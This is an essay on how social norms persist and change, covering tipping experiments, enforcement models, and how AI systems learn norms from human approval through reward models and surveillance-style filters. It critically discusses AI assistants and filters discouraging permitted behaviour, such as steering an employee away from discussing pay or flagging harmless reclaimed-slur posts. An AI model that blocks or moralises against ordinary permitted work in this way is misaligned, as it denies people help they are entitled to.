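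Deviators in the model go back to the norm unless enough others join them. If they never went back, their numbers would build up, and at a 5 percent deviation rate, four of the ten would be talking after about ten periods. A sanction that brings deviators back into line therefore does much more to preserve a norm than one that punishes them but leaves them defiant. Less deviance probably means a longer wait for the norm to change, but the length of the wait depends heavily on how people deviate.

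### Groups that set their own penalties

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, put groups of real people in a similar trap. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each period, a computer paired every participant with a random member of their group, and both chose either blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then, in each period, each participant had some chance of coming to prefer green, so that eventually everyone would have earned more if the whole group had changed to green. Participants knew how this worked, so pluralistic ignorance could not explain a failure to change.

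Two people whose colours did not match paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group chose the other colour. The first to try green therefore paid the most. The researchers defined the tipping threshold as the share of people choosing green at which a participant who prefers green should join them, even if she thinks her own choice will not speed up the change. It equals

0.5 − 0.5 × b/p

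where b is the extra amount she earns from her preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. If b is 14 percent of p, the threshold is 43 percent of the group. If the penalty falls far enough for b to be 54 percent of p, the threshold is 23 percent.

A participant may switch earlier if she thinks her example will bring the change forward. If she expects to bring it forward by γ periods, her personal threshold is 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γ)b/p, and she will go first if this is below zero. In a group with a tipping threshold of 43 percent, she will go first only if she expects to bring the change forward by more than six periods. In a group with a threshold of 23 percent, one period is enough. So when the penalty is heavy, going first is worthwhile only for people who believe they can speed up the change a great deal.

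Andreoni and colleagues used plausible assumptions about these expectations to predict that groups would almost always change if the tipping threshold was below 35 percent and almost never if it was much higher. They ran six groups in each of nine conditions.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
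| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster information about others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Reward for those who lead the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions, the 96 percent success rate that the paper reports. This strongly supports the idea that penalties can lock in a norm, since cutting the penalty was enough for five of six groups to abandon it. It gives weaker support for a precise limit of 35 percent, because the three thresholds that the researchers set were some way from that figure.

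The most surprising result came from the groups that set their own penalties. They could have made green cheap to try, but they set the penalties too high, and five of the six groups stayed with blue. According to a summary of the study by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, participants who still preferred blue first chose high penalties to protect it. Those who preferred green then began to choose high penalties too, to avoid the cost of a messy transition. People who had just lost a lot of money in a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty. This didn't require anyone to feign sincerity. Similarly, an employee who wants her colleagues to talk about pay might support a ban on it if a few awkward conversations had made the office unpleasant.

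The conditions in the lower part of the table show that factors other than the size of the penalty also matter. A poll or clear information about what people preferred usually led the group to abandon the old norm, even though the tipping threshold was still 43 percent. (The working paper's figures for these two conditions add up to nine groups out of twelve, while the later summary gives ten.) Faster information about what people were doing did not help and even reduced the number of attempts to start a change, probably because participants saw sooner that most others were sticking with blue. A reward for leaders produced more early deviators in every group, but it did not encourage the slightly more cautious people who had to follow them.

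The people who went first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity. Even when the change succeeded, most of them earned less than they would have if everyone had stayed with blue.

The sessions lasted less than 75 minutes, and the penalty was a loss for both members of a mismatched pair. Real sanctions usually hurt the deviator more than the person who imposes them. That could make people even more willing to set high sanctions, although the experiment did not test this.

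### When enforcement undermines a rule

So far, harsher sanctions have always made a norm last longer. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) shows how they can fail. In its model, people choose how far to go in some behaviour, such as tax evasion, and each is then paired with a random partner. People do worse the more their behaviour differs from their partner's, and the more everyone else misbehaves. A law sets an upper limit. Anyone caught exceeding it pays a fine and has to come down to the limit.

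A stricter law can produce less compliance than a mild one, because the authorities depend partly on private reports to catch people who break it. A law-abiding person has a reason to report a partner who breaks the law, since reporting will bring the partner's behaviour closer to her own. But if the legal limit is far below what most people do, many will break it, and few law-abiding people will be left to report them. People then expect to get away with it, so even more of them break the law.

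Suppose a firm bans employees from posting lists of salaries. Most would never post one, and some may report a colleague who does. If the firm instead bans any mention of pay, even to a friend over lunch, most employees will soon break the rule, and few will want to report anyone else.

Raising the fine has a different effect from lowering the limit. According to Acemoglu and Jackson, higher fines and better public enforcement reduce the number of people who break the law, but those who still break it go further. The fine deters mild offenders, and those who remain adjust their behaviour to one another.

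Tax evasion shows why private reports matter. In an article about their research, Acemoglu and Jackson write that people in Greece evaded 30 percent of taxes in 2011, compared with 7 percent in the UK, and they link the Greek figure partly to a lack of whistle-blowing. The countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the model more than it tests it.

In the model, tightening a law gradually works better because norms can tighten along with it. The same article gives the example of smoking bans, which first covered places such as restaurants and cinemas, and later offices. But gradualism isn't always necessary. Acemoglu and Jackson cite US civil rights legislation, after which norms changed significantly and quickly.

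Andreoni's experiment and Acemoglu and Jackson's model of law differ mainly in how penalties are imposed. In the experiment, the computer penalized every mismatched pair without anyone having to report it. In the model, the chance of a penalty depends on other people's willingness to help, which shrinks as the rule becomes less popular. Enforcement is therefore most likely to preserve a norm if it penalizes deviators while they are still few and does not need help from people who dislike the norm. It also helps if sanctions keep those people from finding out how many others share their view.

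The same sanctions lose much of their force once breaches are common. A manager who could easily reprimand one employee may hesitate to reprimand six. Heavy enforcement can also give opponents a common grievance and a reason to act together, whereas the long waiting times depended on their acting independently. In Iran, many women have stopped wearing the compulsory headscarf despite fines and arrests.

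Pay secrecy rules seem to fall in between. In the survey by Denice and colleagues, many workers broke them, but workers under a ban still talked about pay less than others did. If people break the rule quietly, with coworkers they trust, most of the office can go on believing that nobody discusses pay even when many do.

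## How AI systems learn which behaviour to discourage

Software that discourages breaches of a norm must be able to recognise them. A firm could give it a list of rules, but many norms are hard to put into words. Few people could say exactly how much to tip or how close to stand in conversation, though they notice when somebody gets it wrong. An AI system therefore has to learn much of what counts as acceptable from examples of what people do and what they approve of. What it learns depends on whose approval it is given and whether that approval is sincere.

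### Norms as patterns of approval

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that developers should aim for appropriateness. They point out that a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should behave differently, just as people behave differently with friends and at the office.

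On this account, norms determine what is appropriate among strangers. A behaviour is a norm if people throughout a society encourage it, or discourage the alternative, and keep doing so because people have done so before. Sanctions here include signs of approval, and they can affect people other than their target. If two employees complain over lunch about a colleague who told others her salary, everyone at the table learns something about the norm against disclosing pay, even if she never hears of the complaint.

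Bicchieri's definition refers to what people believe and prefer, while this one refers only to what they sanction and why they keep doing it. If people scold anyone who mentions pay, silence about pay is a norm by this definition, whether or not the scolders are sincere. Norms defined this way are easier for a machine to learn, since it can observe sanctions but not beliefs. However, a system could identify the norm correctly without learning how many people would like to be rid of it.

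Leibo and colleagues model a person much as one might model a chatbot, with a store of memories and a network that continues whatever pattern it finds there. Suppose an employee remembers several occasions on which someone named a salary and the conversation simply carried on. Now change one of those memories so that a colleague snaps at the speaker. If the change makes her less likely to name her own salary, she is sensitive to that sanction. In slightly simplified notation,

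p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m)

where a is the action, o is the situation, m is her memory and m′ is the same memory with the sanction added. She doesn't have to be the person who got snapped at.

With precedent, each person becomes likely to adopt a new behaviour only once it appears in a certain minimum share of her relevant memories. This minimum resembles one of Granovetter's thresholds, but the unit is remembered examples rather than people.

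One conjecture is that a group tends to keep an established norm, because each sanction both discourages the breach and sets a precedent for more sanctions. Another is that newcomers learn the norm by watching others enforce it. An AI system in an office would be such a newcomer, and if it also rebuked people, everyone else would learn from its rebukes too.

Leibo and colleagues consider the objection that this would preserve whatever norms a group happens to have. They reply that demands for reform also come from ideas about what is appropriate for a particular kind of person. A union representative, for example, may think that someone in her position ought to speak up about pay. Norms also shift as the balance of power and numbers between groups changes, and governments can change them too. US states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, for instance, which allowed researchers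 to show that legalisation itself affected attitudes.

Still, the theory gives little reason to expect quick change. One person acting alone can disrupt a norm but not replace it, and unwritten norms are very hard to change on purpose. The reply also concerns change among people, so it doesn't show that an AI system trained on their past sanctions would change with them.

### Why not look for values everyone could share

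Some researchers hope to give AI systems the values that people would agree on if they knew more and thought for longer. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues doubt that such agreement exists (*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, 2025). People disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need or rewards for effort, and many such disagreements survive education and debate. Societies hold together anyway because they have courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. The quilt in the title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing very different patches together.

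Leibo and colleagues argue that a developer who tries to build in a single correct set of values risks imposing one group's values on everyone else. They would instead give AI systems more information about their setting, let communities adjust the systems, and divide authority over them among users, app developers, platforms and regulators. The systems would also keep learning after release, mainly from approval and disapproval.

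That is a safeguard against value lock-in, where something holds values to the past so that they stop adapting or adapt much more slowly. But a system that learns from sanctions can only change as fast as the sanctions do. In the sequence that Bicchieri and Funcke describe, people abandon their normative expectations after behaviour has changed. If they keep disapproving until then, a system that learns from their disapproval will be among the last to adapt.

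The 2025 paper also accepts that a society can function while many of its members only pretend to agree with its rules. This is probably true, and such pretence may be a good way to keep the peace between groups with different religions. It is less attractive when most people in a group would like to drop a norm, because a system that learns from their conduct will learn the pretence. It is also hard to tell an important rule from a silly one when people punish breaches of both in the same way, as Leibo and colleagues note.

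### Normative competence

Normative competence is the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them and adjust. A new employee who has it can join almost any office and soon know what not to say. The case for giving it to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, is that no set of instructions covers everything. Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a retailer, and a salesperson for one supplier sends an email insulting a political party. Some communities would want the agent to hold this against the supplier, others would consider it irrelevant, and either might change their view in a few years. The agent therefore has to judge what the norm is where and when it is working.

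One way to measure this competence is to compare an agent with another that knew all the norms from the start. The first agent is competent to within ε if it does at most ε worse. If the only way to discover a rule is to break it and be punished, there is a limit to how small ε can be, because even an excellent learner will do worse than an agent that already knew the rule.

The same difficulty arises when people stop enforcing a norm. If breaking the norm is the only way to discover this, an agent that avoids risks will keep obeying it.

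An agent is competent if it avoids punishment, and compliant if it follows the community's rules even when nobody would catch it breaking them. Compliance is reassuring in an agent clever enough to cheat unnoticed. But one way people learn that a norm is weakening is by seeing breaches go unpunished, and a perfectly compliant agent never commits any.

A developer could also build agents that penalise others, for example by refusing to deal with a firm that ignores court orders. A good reason to do so is that firms would have less incentive to behave well if agents replaced many human customers and business partners but never penalised anyone. However, such an agent could also refuse to deal with someone whose only offence was to break an unpopular norm.

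### How approval becomes a reward

Developers usually train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chatbot writes two replies to the same message, and a human rater picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which replies raters will prefer, and gives each reply a score. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies. If raters tend to prefer replies that discourage talking about pay, the chatbot learns to discourage it, even if nobody writes a rule against it.

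Suppose 100 raters compare two replies to an employee who wants to post her salary in her team's chat. One reply helps her, and the other warns her that doing so is unprofessional. Forty raters support the norm against discussing pay, and 60 privately reject it. If they all voted according to their own views, the warning would get 40 votes. But if 45 of the 60 hide their opinion and choose the warning, the data will contain 85 votes for it, more than twice the norm's actual support among the raters.

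A common kind of reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. To match the 85 votes, the model has to score the warning ln(85/15), or about 1.73 points, above the helpful reply. With honest votes, the warning would score about 0.41 points below it. So the hidden opinions do more than exaggerate the norm's support. They reverse the direction of the training. This doesn't take 45 people either, since 11 of the 60 would be enough to give the warning a majority.

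Training can then exaggerate the majority's preference. In the usual mathematical treatment, it multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(d/β), where d is the difference between their scores and β sets how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. If the two replies were equally likely at first, the chatbot will give the warning 85 percent of the time when β is 1 and 97 percent of the time when β is 0.5. In the second case, the 15 raters who openly objected will have almost no influence.

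This problem remains even when raters vote honestly. If 51 raters prefer the warning and 49 prefer the helpful reply, a chatbot that always gives the higher-scoring reply will give everyone the warning. A sincere majority can also be wrong. White majorities in parts of the United States once supported racial segregation, and a machine trained on an accurate survey of their opinions would have learned to support it too.

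How often raters hide their views is uncertain, and the figure of 45 is only an illustration. Someone who rates conversations between strangers, alone at a screen, has less to fear than an employee in a meeting. But the data can mislead even if raters hide nothing. If the developer asks which reply is more appropriate for a workplace, a rater who dislikes pay secrecy may honestly choose the warning because she knows that most offices discourage talk about pay. The developer may then mistake her view of what other people expect for her own preference.

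Raters may also be following instructions. Leibo and colleagues compare them to jurors rather than voters, because a company can ask them to apply a detailed rubric on its behalf. In that case, 85 votes for the warning could mean only that most raters had read the rubric correctly. The same score could therefore reflect the raters' wishes, their beliefs about others or their employer's policy.

Chatbots also learn norms from the huge amounts of text developers train them on before any rater is involved. People who care strongly about a norm probably write more about it than people who don't. Leibo and colleagues observe that social media users can share an outraged post at the press of a button to show which group they belong to, and that the resulting pile-on can create an illusion of unanimity.

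### What follows if the support is feigned

Pluralistic ignorance, in which people wrongly assume that others support a norm, could mislead a norm-enforcing AI. Suppose a firm asks its staff which rules its new office assistant should follow. Most of them list silence about pay because they assume their colleagues want it, so the assistant wrongly learns that staff support the rule. Learning from employees' behaviour instead of their answers would probably give the same result.

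The assistant's advice then makes the norm look more popular than it is. When it advises an employee not to mention her salary, she may assume that her colleagues disapprove of discussing pay. If she concludes that she is alone in disliking the norm, she is less likely to raise the subject, so she and the others who dislike it don't find one another. The next round of training data may then lack their objections.

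The first of these effects follows almost directly from how such a system learns. The other two depend on how people interpret what a machine does, which is harder to predict. In the experiment by Willer and colleagues, people took criticism of a dissenter as a sign of sincerity, but the critic was a person. An employee who knows that her firm bought the assistant ready-made may learn nothing about her colleagues from it. Researchers could test this by showing some employees an assistant that discourages talk about pay and others one that doesn't, then asking both groups to guess how many of their colleagues support the norm.

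The stakes can be much higher than in the salary example. In the 1970s, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans tended to overestimate how many other white people favoured strict segregation. A system that treated white people's silence as agreement would also have overestimated that support.

### Norms that change after training

Even a system that learns a norm correctly can go on following it after the norm has changed. In early 2020, much of Europe gave up the handshake within weeks. A robot receptionist trained in 2019 to shake hands would have kept offering its hand. Some training material is out of date from the start. For instance, developers have tried taking examples of good behaviour from children's stories, and older stories may reflect ideas about parenting that many parents have since given up.

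Continual learning would help, but the system would still need to decide when to treat a breach as a sign of change. When Steve Jobs and Mark Zuckerberg wore casual clothes to work, an observer with conventional ideas about office dress would have seen them as breaking a dress code. They now look like early examples of a new norm, but the observer could not have known from their clothes that others would follow.

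A system that updates too readily will copy a few eccentrics and behave inappropriately, while one that updates too slowly will overstate support for a norm just as people are starting to abandon it. Slow updating is likely when early signs of change are rare. Suppose only one breach in 50 is such a sign. A system that treats every breach as a mere violation will be right 98 percent of the time, but it will miss all the cases that matter for norm change. If its developer rewards only accuracy, training will do little to correct this.

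### Why reformers may get poor ratings

The raters in the examples so far knew what they thought of the norm, but their first reaction to someone who challenges it may be simple irritation. In *Why Moral Progress is Annoying*, Westra and Kelly (2024) describe what they call the eyeroll heuristic, the habit of assuming that a moral demand can't be important if it is preachy and annoying. They mention women in the 1970s who complained about sexual harassment at work, and whose employers called them prudish and said they couldn't take a joke.

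The philosophers Westra and Kelly explain this by what they call norm psychology, the mental machinery that lets people follow local norms without much thought. When the norms around a person no longer match the ones she has absorbed, ordinary interactions become awkward and tiring. A traveller abroad feels this, and so does someone whose colleagues have started to share their pronouns. The feeling is a response to unfamiliarity and would be much the same whether or not the new norm was an improvement, so it is poor evidence against the norm.

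One could object that the irritation is useful because it keeps out bad new norms, even if it also keeps out a few good ones. Westra and Kelly accept that it sometimes keeps out harmful norms, but they argue that its function is to make people conform to those around them, not to do this. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because if most proposed norms were harmful, a reaction that held back all of them could still do more good than harm, whatever its function. Westra and Kelly do show that the reaction cannot distinguish harmful proposals from others.

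Westra and Kelly's argument is about people, but it has a likely implication for approval ratings. Suppose raters score messages for tone, and in one message an employee urges her colleagues to share their salaries. Some raters will find her preachy, even if they would agree with her on reflection. A colleague who replies that pay is a private matter may just seem polite, because his request is familiar. A reward model trained on those scores would learn to score his message higher than hers. The penalty would probably be largest for the first people to challenge a norm, since the friction should fade as the new behaviour becomes familiar. In Granovetter's model, the silence of these first challengers does the most to keep the norm in place.

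The bias can also favour new norms. If most raters belong to a group that already takes a new norm for granted, people who still follow the old one may irritate them. Researchers could test this by asking raters from different age groups and countries to judge pairs of messages written in the same tone, one requesting a familiar behaviour and the other an unfamiliar one.

### What developers say they want

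Developers' guidelines do not ask AI models to enforce conventional morality. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance as a fault. It allows Claude to reach unconventional conclusions when discussing ethics, and Anthropic hopes that Claude's ethics won't be limited by the mistakes of its own time. But Claude is supposed to keep a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour in its actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for the models behind ChatGPT, tells them to be willing to discuss controversial topics and not to steer users towards an agenda of their own.

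These documents suggest that developers did not set out to build moral police. A chatbot that followed them would probably help the employee write her message about pay and might tell her about her legal rights. The preference for conventional action also has a good justification, since an agent that acted on its own unusual moral conclusions could do a lot of damage.

But a rule against moralising may not catch everything that discourages a breach. If the chatbot offers the employee a "more professional" version of her message that leaves out her salary, few people would call that a lecture, but her colleagues still won't learn what she earns. The training described above may also fail to produce the behaviour a company sets out in its guidelines. And those guidelines are of limited help when a firm builds a monitoring tool on a model and supplies its own rules about what to flag.

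### What a system would need to know about a disputed norm

Defenders of appropriateness can reply that much of this criticism assumes a single system that learns one average norm for everyone. They propose systems that learn from particular communities. An assistant at a firm might learn that the engineers compare salaries freely and the sales staff never do. It could then tell the employee that some colleagues would welcome her message and others would mind, which is more useful than a warning and leaves the choice to her.

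A system could also detect conflicts between written rules and actual practice. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a road with a speed limit of 65 miles per hour on which other drivers expect everyone to do 75. An office handbook may likewise forbid employees to discuss pay, even though they do so every week. A system that had only read the handbook would miss the competing norm, which it could learn by observing the office.

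This is a good reply when people disagree openly, but it is much weaker when they hide their disagreement, because a system can't learn about disagreement that isn't in its data. In the example with 100 raters, a developer who kept every vote instead of training on the majority's choice would know that 15 people objected, but would still miss the other 45 who hid their objections.

A developer could check for pluralistic ignorance by doing what Bursztyn and colleagues did in Riyadh, comparing people's private views with their guesses about one another, in this case among the raters. If 40 percent support a norm but the average guess is 85 percent, the raters are overestimating its support. The developer would also need to record the date of each answer and some information about the rater's group, to see whether support was falling and among whom.

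A method called randomised response gives some protection to raters who don't trust a promise of privacy. Each rater secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she says that she supports the norm, whatever she thinks. If it lands tails, she answers truthfully. Nobody can tell from a single "yes" what she believes, but the developer can still estimate overall support. With 100 raters and true support of 40 percent, about 50 will say yes because of the coin and another 20 because they support the norm. The developer can subtract the expected 50 from the total of 70 and estimate that 20 of the other 50 raters, or 40 percent, support the norm. With so few raters, though, chance could easily shift the estimate by ten percentage points either way, so a real survey would need many more.

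The hardest data to collect would be on tolerated deviance. A rebuke often leaves a record, such as a complaint or an angry reply, while a breach that everyone ignores may leave none. A system that sees only ten rebukes can't tell whether people broke the norm 12 times and were usually rebuked, or broke it 500 times and were usually ignored. It would need to observe ordinary conversations as well. In their 2025 paper, Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that giving AI systems this much context means collecting personal data, and they call for strong privacy protections. Even with those protections, if a firm started recording its employees' lunchtime conversations to find out how often they talked about pay, the employees would probably soon talk about it less.

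## What changes when enforcement is automatic

An employee who overhears a colleague naming her salary will often ignore it, perhaps because he doesn't care or thinks it is none of his business. A program that scans the office's messages can react every time. How much difference that makes depends on how often people ignored such remarks before.

### How often people do nothing

In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), including Bicchieri, tested whether AI models understand this kind of restraint. They took 450 everyday breaches of norms from a collection of situations described on Reddit, and asked 871 American raters what an observer would do about each breach and what an observer should do. The options included doing nothing, gossiping, telling an authority, and avoiding, confronting or praising the person. The observer could be a relative or close friend, someone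 less close, such as a coworker, or a stranger.

Raters chose "do nothing" in about 22 percent of cases when the observer was a close tie, 38 percent for weak ties and 60 percent for strangers. They chose direct confrontation in 35, 12.5 and 8 percent, respectively. A stranger's silence is nevertheless poor evidence of approval, because raters found 78 percent of the breaches socially inappropriate and attributed anger, contempt and disgust to strangers more often than to close ties. They presumably expected strangers to hold back because a stranger has little standing to intervene.

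Six language models released in 2025 answered the same questions and predicted more sanctions than people did, especially gossip and verbal confrontation. The three open models overpredicted most, by up to 66 percent for gossip among weak ties. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. But the closed models and one of the open ones shifted towards inaction when the observer was a stranger.

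The models also made different mistakes. Llama 4 Scout identified 96 percent of the reactions that raters expected from strangers, but 31 percent of its predictions were reactions the raters did not expect. Claude Opus 4.5 identified only 73 percent, and 20 percent of its predictions were false alarms. Their overall scores were similar, but a moderation tool that relied on Llama's predictions would probably intervene more often.

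These results concern the models' predictions about observers, not what the models themselves would do. A model that expects coworkers to gossip might still help an employee post her salary. Rai and colleagues used only American raters and did not vary the wording of their prompts. They also warn that people tend to overestimate how much others punish. If their raters did so, real observers are even more lenient than the figures indicate, and the models' error is larger.

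A wrong prediction can still do harm. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot how her coworkers would take a message about pay, and it predicts gossip and an angry reply when most of them would not mind. She may keep quiet for fear of a sanction that nobody was going to impose. Rai and colleagues say many such conversations would likely lead people to think their communities more punitive than they are, though they have not shown that this happens. They call this effect AI-mediated pluralistic ignorance.

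### Three kinds of slack

Even a system that predicted human reactions perfectly could change how much deviance a group tolerates, because software can act on violations that people miss or let pass.

Some breaches go undetected. In most offices, managers don't hear most conversations about pay. A program that reads every message on the company's chat tool can detect the conversations held there, but not those held in person.

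People can also choose to ignore a breach they have noticed. A manager who overhears two engineers comparing offers can ignore them, but a rule that deletes every message containing a salary figure applies every time. People also use this discretion to favour their friends, however. Ben Wizner, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, accepts that perfect enforcement might in theory remove some bias from policing, but doubts that it would in practice.

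People also need private space to try something out before anyone judges it. An employee may want to draft her message, show it to one friend and wait a day before deciding whether to send it. If a writing assistant flags the first draft as unprofessional, she meets disapproval before she has decided what she thinks. This can discourage her from sending the message even if nobody would have punished her for it.

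The effect of an AI system depends on which of these it removes. Suppose employees break the norm against talking about pay 100 times a year. Managers notice 20 of these breaches, penalise 12 and let 8 pass. The table shows what would happen if the number of breaches stayed the same and managers kept excusing two in five of those they knew about.

| Arrangement | Penalised | Noticed and let pass | Unnoticed |
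|---|---|---|---|
| Managers detect and decide | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| Managers detect, penalty is automatic | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Software detects, managers decide | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Software detects, penalty is automatic | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Making only the penalty automatic adds just eight penalties, but it eliminates tolerated deviance, so employees no longer see known breaches go unpunished. Making only detection automatic multiplies both penalties and tolerated breaches by five, bringing the tolerated breaches to 40. Employees could learn from these that the rule has little force, but only if they hear about them, which they won't if the alerts go only to a manager's inbox.

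The number of breaches would not really stay at 100. Once employees learned that the software caught everything, many would stop.

### Laws that nobody could fully enforce

The best-known argument for preserving slack in enforcement comes from writers on surveillance. In *We Should All Have Something To Hide*, Marlinspike (2013) pointed out that Minnesota had just legalised same-sex marriage, although its sodomy laws had made homosexuality effectively illegal until 2001, and that Colorado and Washington had just legalised marijuana. He asked readers to imagine that police in these states had caught and jailed every offender since the 1850s. He then asked how people could have decided that marijuana should be legal if nobody had ever used it.

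In his view, free speech would not be enough, because people can only want what they know. Talking about another way of living doesn't change their desires as much as living that way or knowing someone who does.

In *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, Schneier (2018) describes the stages by which a forbidden practice becomes accepted. A few people experiment in private and find that it does little harm. They form a community, then a political movement, and the practice gradually becomes commonplace, moral and finally legal. He thinks openness eventually won the argument for gay rights, but that privacy was essential at the start. He also suggests that Prohibition might have survived if the US government had had modern surveillance in the 1920s, because sharing recipes for spirits or hiding a speakeasy would have been much harder.

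The argument is plausible for practices that people have to experience, or see others enjoy, before they can judge them fairly. It fits women's suffrage less well, because hardly any women voted illegally before they won the vote. Campaigners persuaded legislators mostly by argument, protest and the example of places that had already changed their laws. Surveillance could still have hindered the movement by exposing its meetings and letters.

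Real enforcement has also never been close to perfect, and the case of marijuana suggests that a lack of information is not always the reason. One reader of Schneier's essay objected that police had arrested marijuana users for years, and that Colorado legalised the drug after more than a decade of post-9/11 surveillance. The reader guessed that the authorities had more important things to worry about. If so, marijuana users benefited from official discretion as well as privacy, and better surveillance alone would not have stopped them.

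People can also learn from places with different rules. Illinois repealed its sodomy law in the early 1960s, about forty years before Minnesota's lost its force, and people in Minnesota could see that nothing terrible had happened in Illinois. Perfect enforcement in Minnesota would not have prevented them from seeing this, so Marlinspike's thought experiment needs the same rule to apply everywhere at once. Police forces have rarely achieved that, but a company that supplies one moderation model to thousands of workplaces could come closer.

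Strict enforcement might even speed up a repeal. Many people put up with a bad law because the police never apply it to them. If every drinker in Congress had gone to jail in 1921, Prohibition might have ended sooner. Wizner tells a story that supports this. In 1987, a Washington newspaper published the video rentals of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. The list contained nothing scandalous, but members of Congress grew nervous about their own rentals and passed a law to protect the privacy of rental records.

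Another of Wizner's stories shows that records of hidden behaviour can weaken a norm instead of protecting it. Prosecutors in Provo, Utah, charged the owner of an adult video store with obscenity, which required them to show that his films fell outside community standards. His lawyer collected figures from hotels and cable companies showing that people in Provo consumed pornography at a much higher rate than the national average. The jury soon acquitted the owner. The figures revealed how common the behaviour was, as an open breach can, without any customer having to come forward. They could do so only because the customers had been free to break the norm unobserved.

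So close surveillance doesn't always prevent norms from changing. The evidence suggests that early enforcement delays change most when people can't learn about the forbidden practice from other places, from arguments or from anonymous data.

### How people behave when a machine is watching

The argument also depends on people holding back when they know they are being watched. Experiments with AI and human observers give some support to this, but none of them tracks a norm over time.

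*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, many of them on hiring, with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought an AI system would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor. They were adapting to what they believed an AI would value, whether or not it did. Similarly, employees who suspect that a chat filter flags any mention of money might avoid the subject entirely, and so restrict themselves more than the firm's rule requires.

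Schlund and Zitek (2024) compared the two kinds of observer more directly, in four experiments with about 1,200 participants. In two of them, people came up with ideas while a human or an algorithm monitored them. Those monitored by the algorithm performed worse and complained more about the monitoring. In other experiments, people facing algorithmic monitoring reported stronger intentions to resist it. Telling people that the monitoring was meant to help them improve, not to evaluate them, weakened these intentions. Automatic enforcement could therefore make some people more cautious and others more defiant, and a norm is likely to change sooner if the defiant ones deviate early.

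Older studies looked at government surveillance after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Penney (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over a 32-month period spanning the disclosures. Views fell by about a fifth. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so these readers avoided something they were entitled to do. The writers' association PEN surveyed about 520 American writers, and roughly one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance (cited in Schneier). These writers chose to answer a survey about surveillance, so they may have been unusually worried about it.

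Stoycheff (2016) reminded some of about 250 participants that the government might be monitoring them online, then asked whether they would comment on a news post about US air strikes. Among people who considered surveillance justified, the reminder made those who thought their opinion unpopular less willing to express it. If the same holds in an office, monitoring would have the strongest silencing effect on employees who already believe they are in the minority, whether or not they are.

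In the earlier model of a ten-person office, where change needs four people to deviate at once, cutting each person's rate of deviance by a fifth, from 10 to 8 percent, more than doubles the average wait for it. This is only an illustration, since reading about terrorism is very different from talking about pay.

### Words that a filter misreads

A filter can also discourage behaviour that no longer breaks the norms of the people involved. Some groups have reclaimed words that outsiders use to insult them. A gay man may affectionately use a slur for a friend, though both would object if a hostile stranger used it. Whether the word is acceptable depends on who is speaking to whom, and a program often can't determine this from a single post.

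Dorn, Kezar and colleagues (2024) tested five language models on posts that used slurs for LGBTQ people in non-derogatory ways. Gender-queer annotators judged whether each post was harmful, given information about who had written it. The models wrongly flagged many harmless posts. They did worst on posts with signs that the writer belonged to the group the slur targets, where none scored above 0.24 out of 1 on a common measure of accuracy.

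In an earlier study, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic comments are, on tweets by drag queens and other well-known users. It rated many of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults, partly to prepare one another for real ones, while white nationalists can express their views in polite words.

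Better training data would correct some of this. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that tools trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if its author was African American. When they told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet's author, the annotators became less likely to call the tweet offensive. The tools had learned a mistake that people make when they lack context, and could repeat it across a whole platform.

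These errors matter for norm change because a group reclaiming a slur is changing a norm. If a platform hides the friendly uses, other users will mostly see hostile ones and may conclude the word is still only an insult. None of these studies measured whether reclaiming a word took longer as a result. The tools are also older than today's models, which may be better at using context when a platform supplies it.

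### Compulsory headscarves in Iran

Iran has used cameras, apps and automatic messages to enforce a dress code that many women now openly ignore. The state made Islamic dress compulsory for women in stages in the early 1980s, according to the timeline in Gulf News' *Iran’s women are ditching hijab. Why regime dares not stop them*, and morality police patrols became common in the 2000s. Over the past decade, many women tested the dress code by showing more of their hair. In September 2022, the morality police detained 22-year-old Mahsa Amini for allegedly wearing her headscarf improperly, and she died in custody. Security forces killed more than 500 people while suppressing the mass protests that followed.

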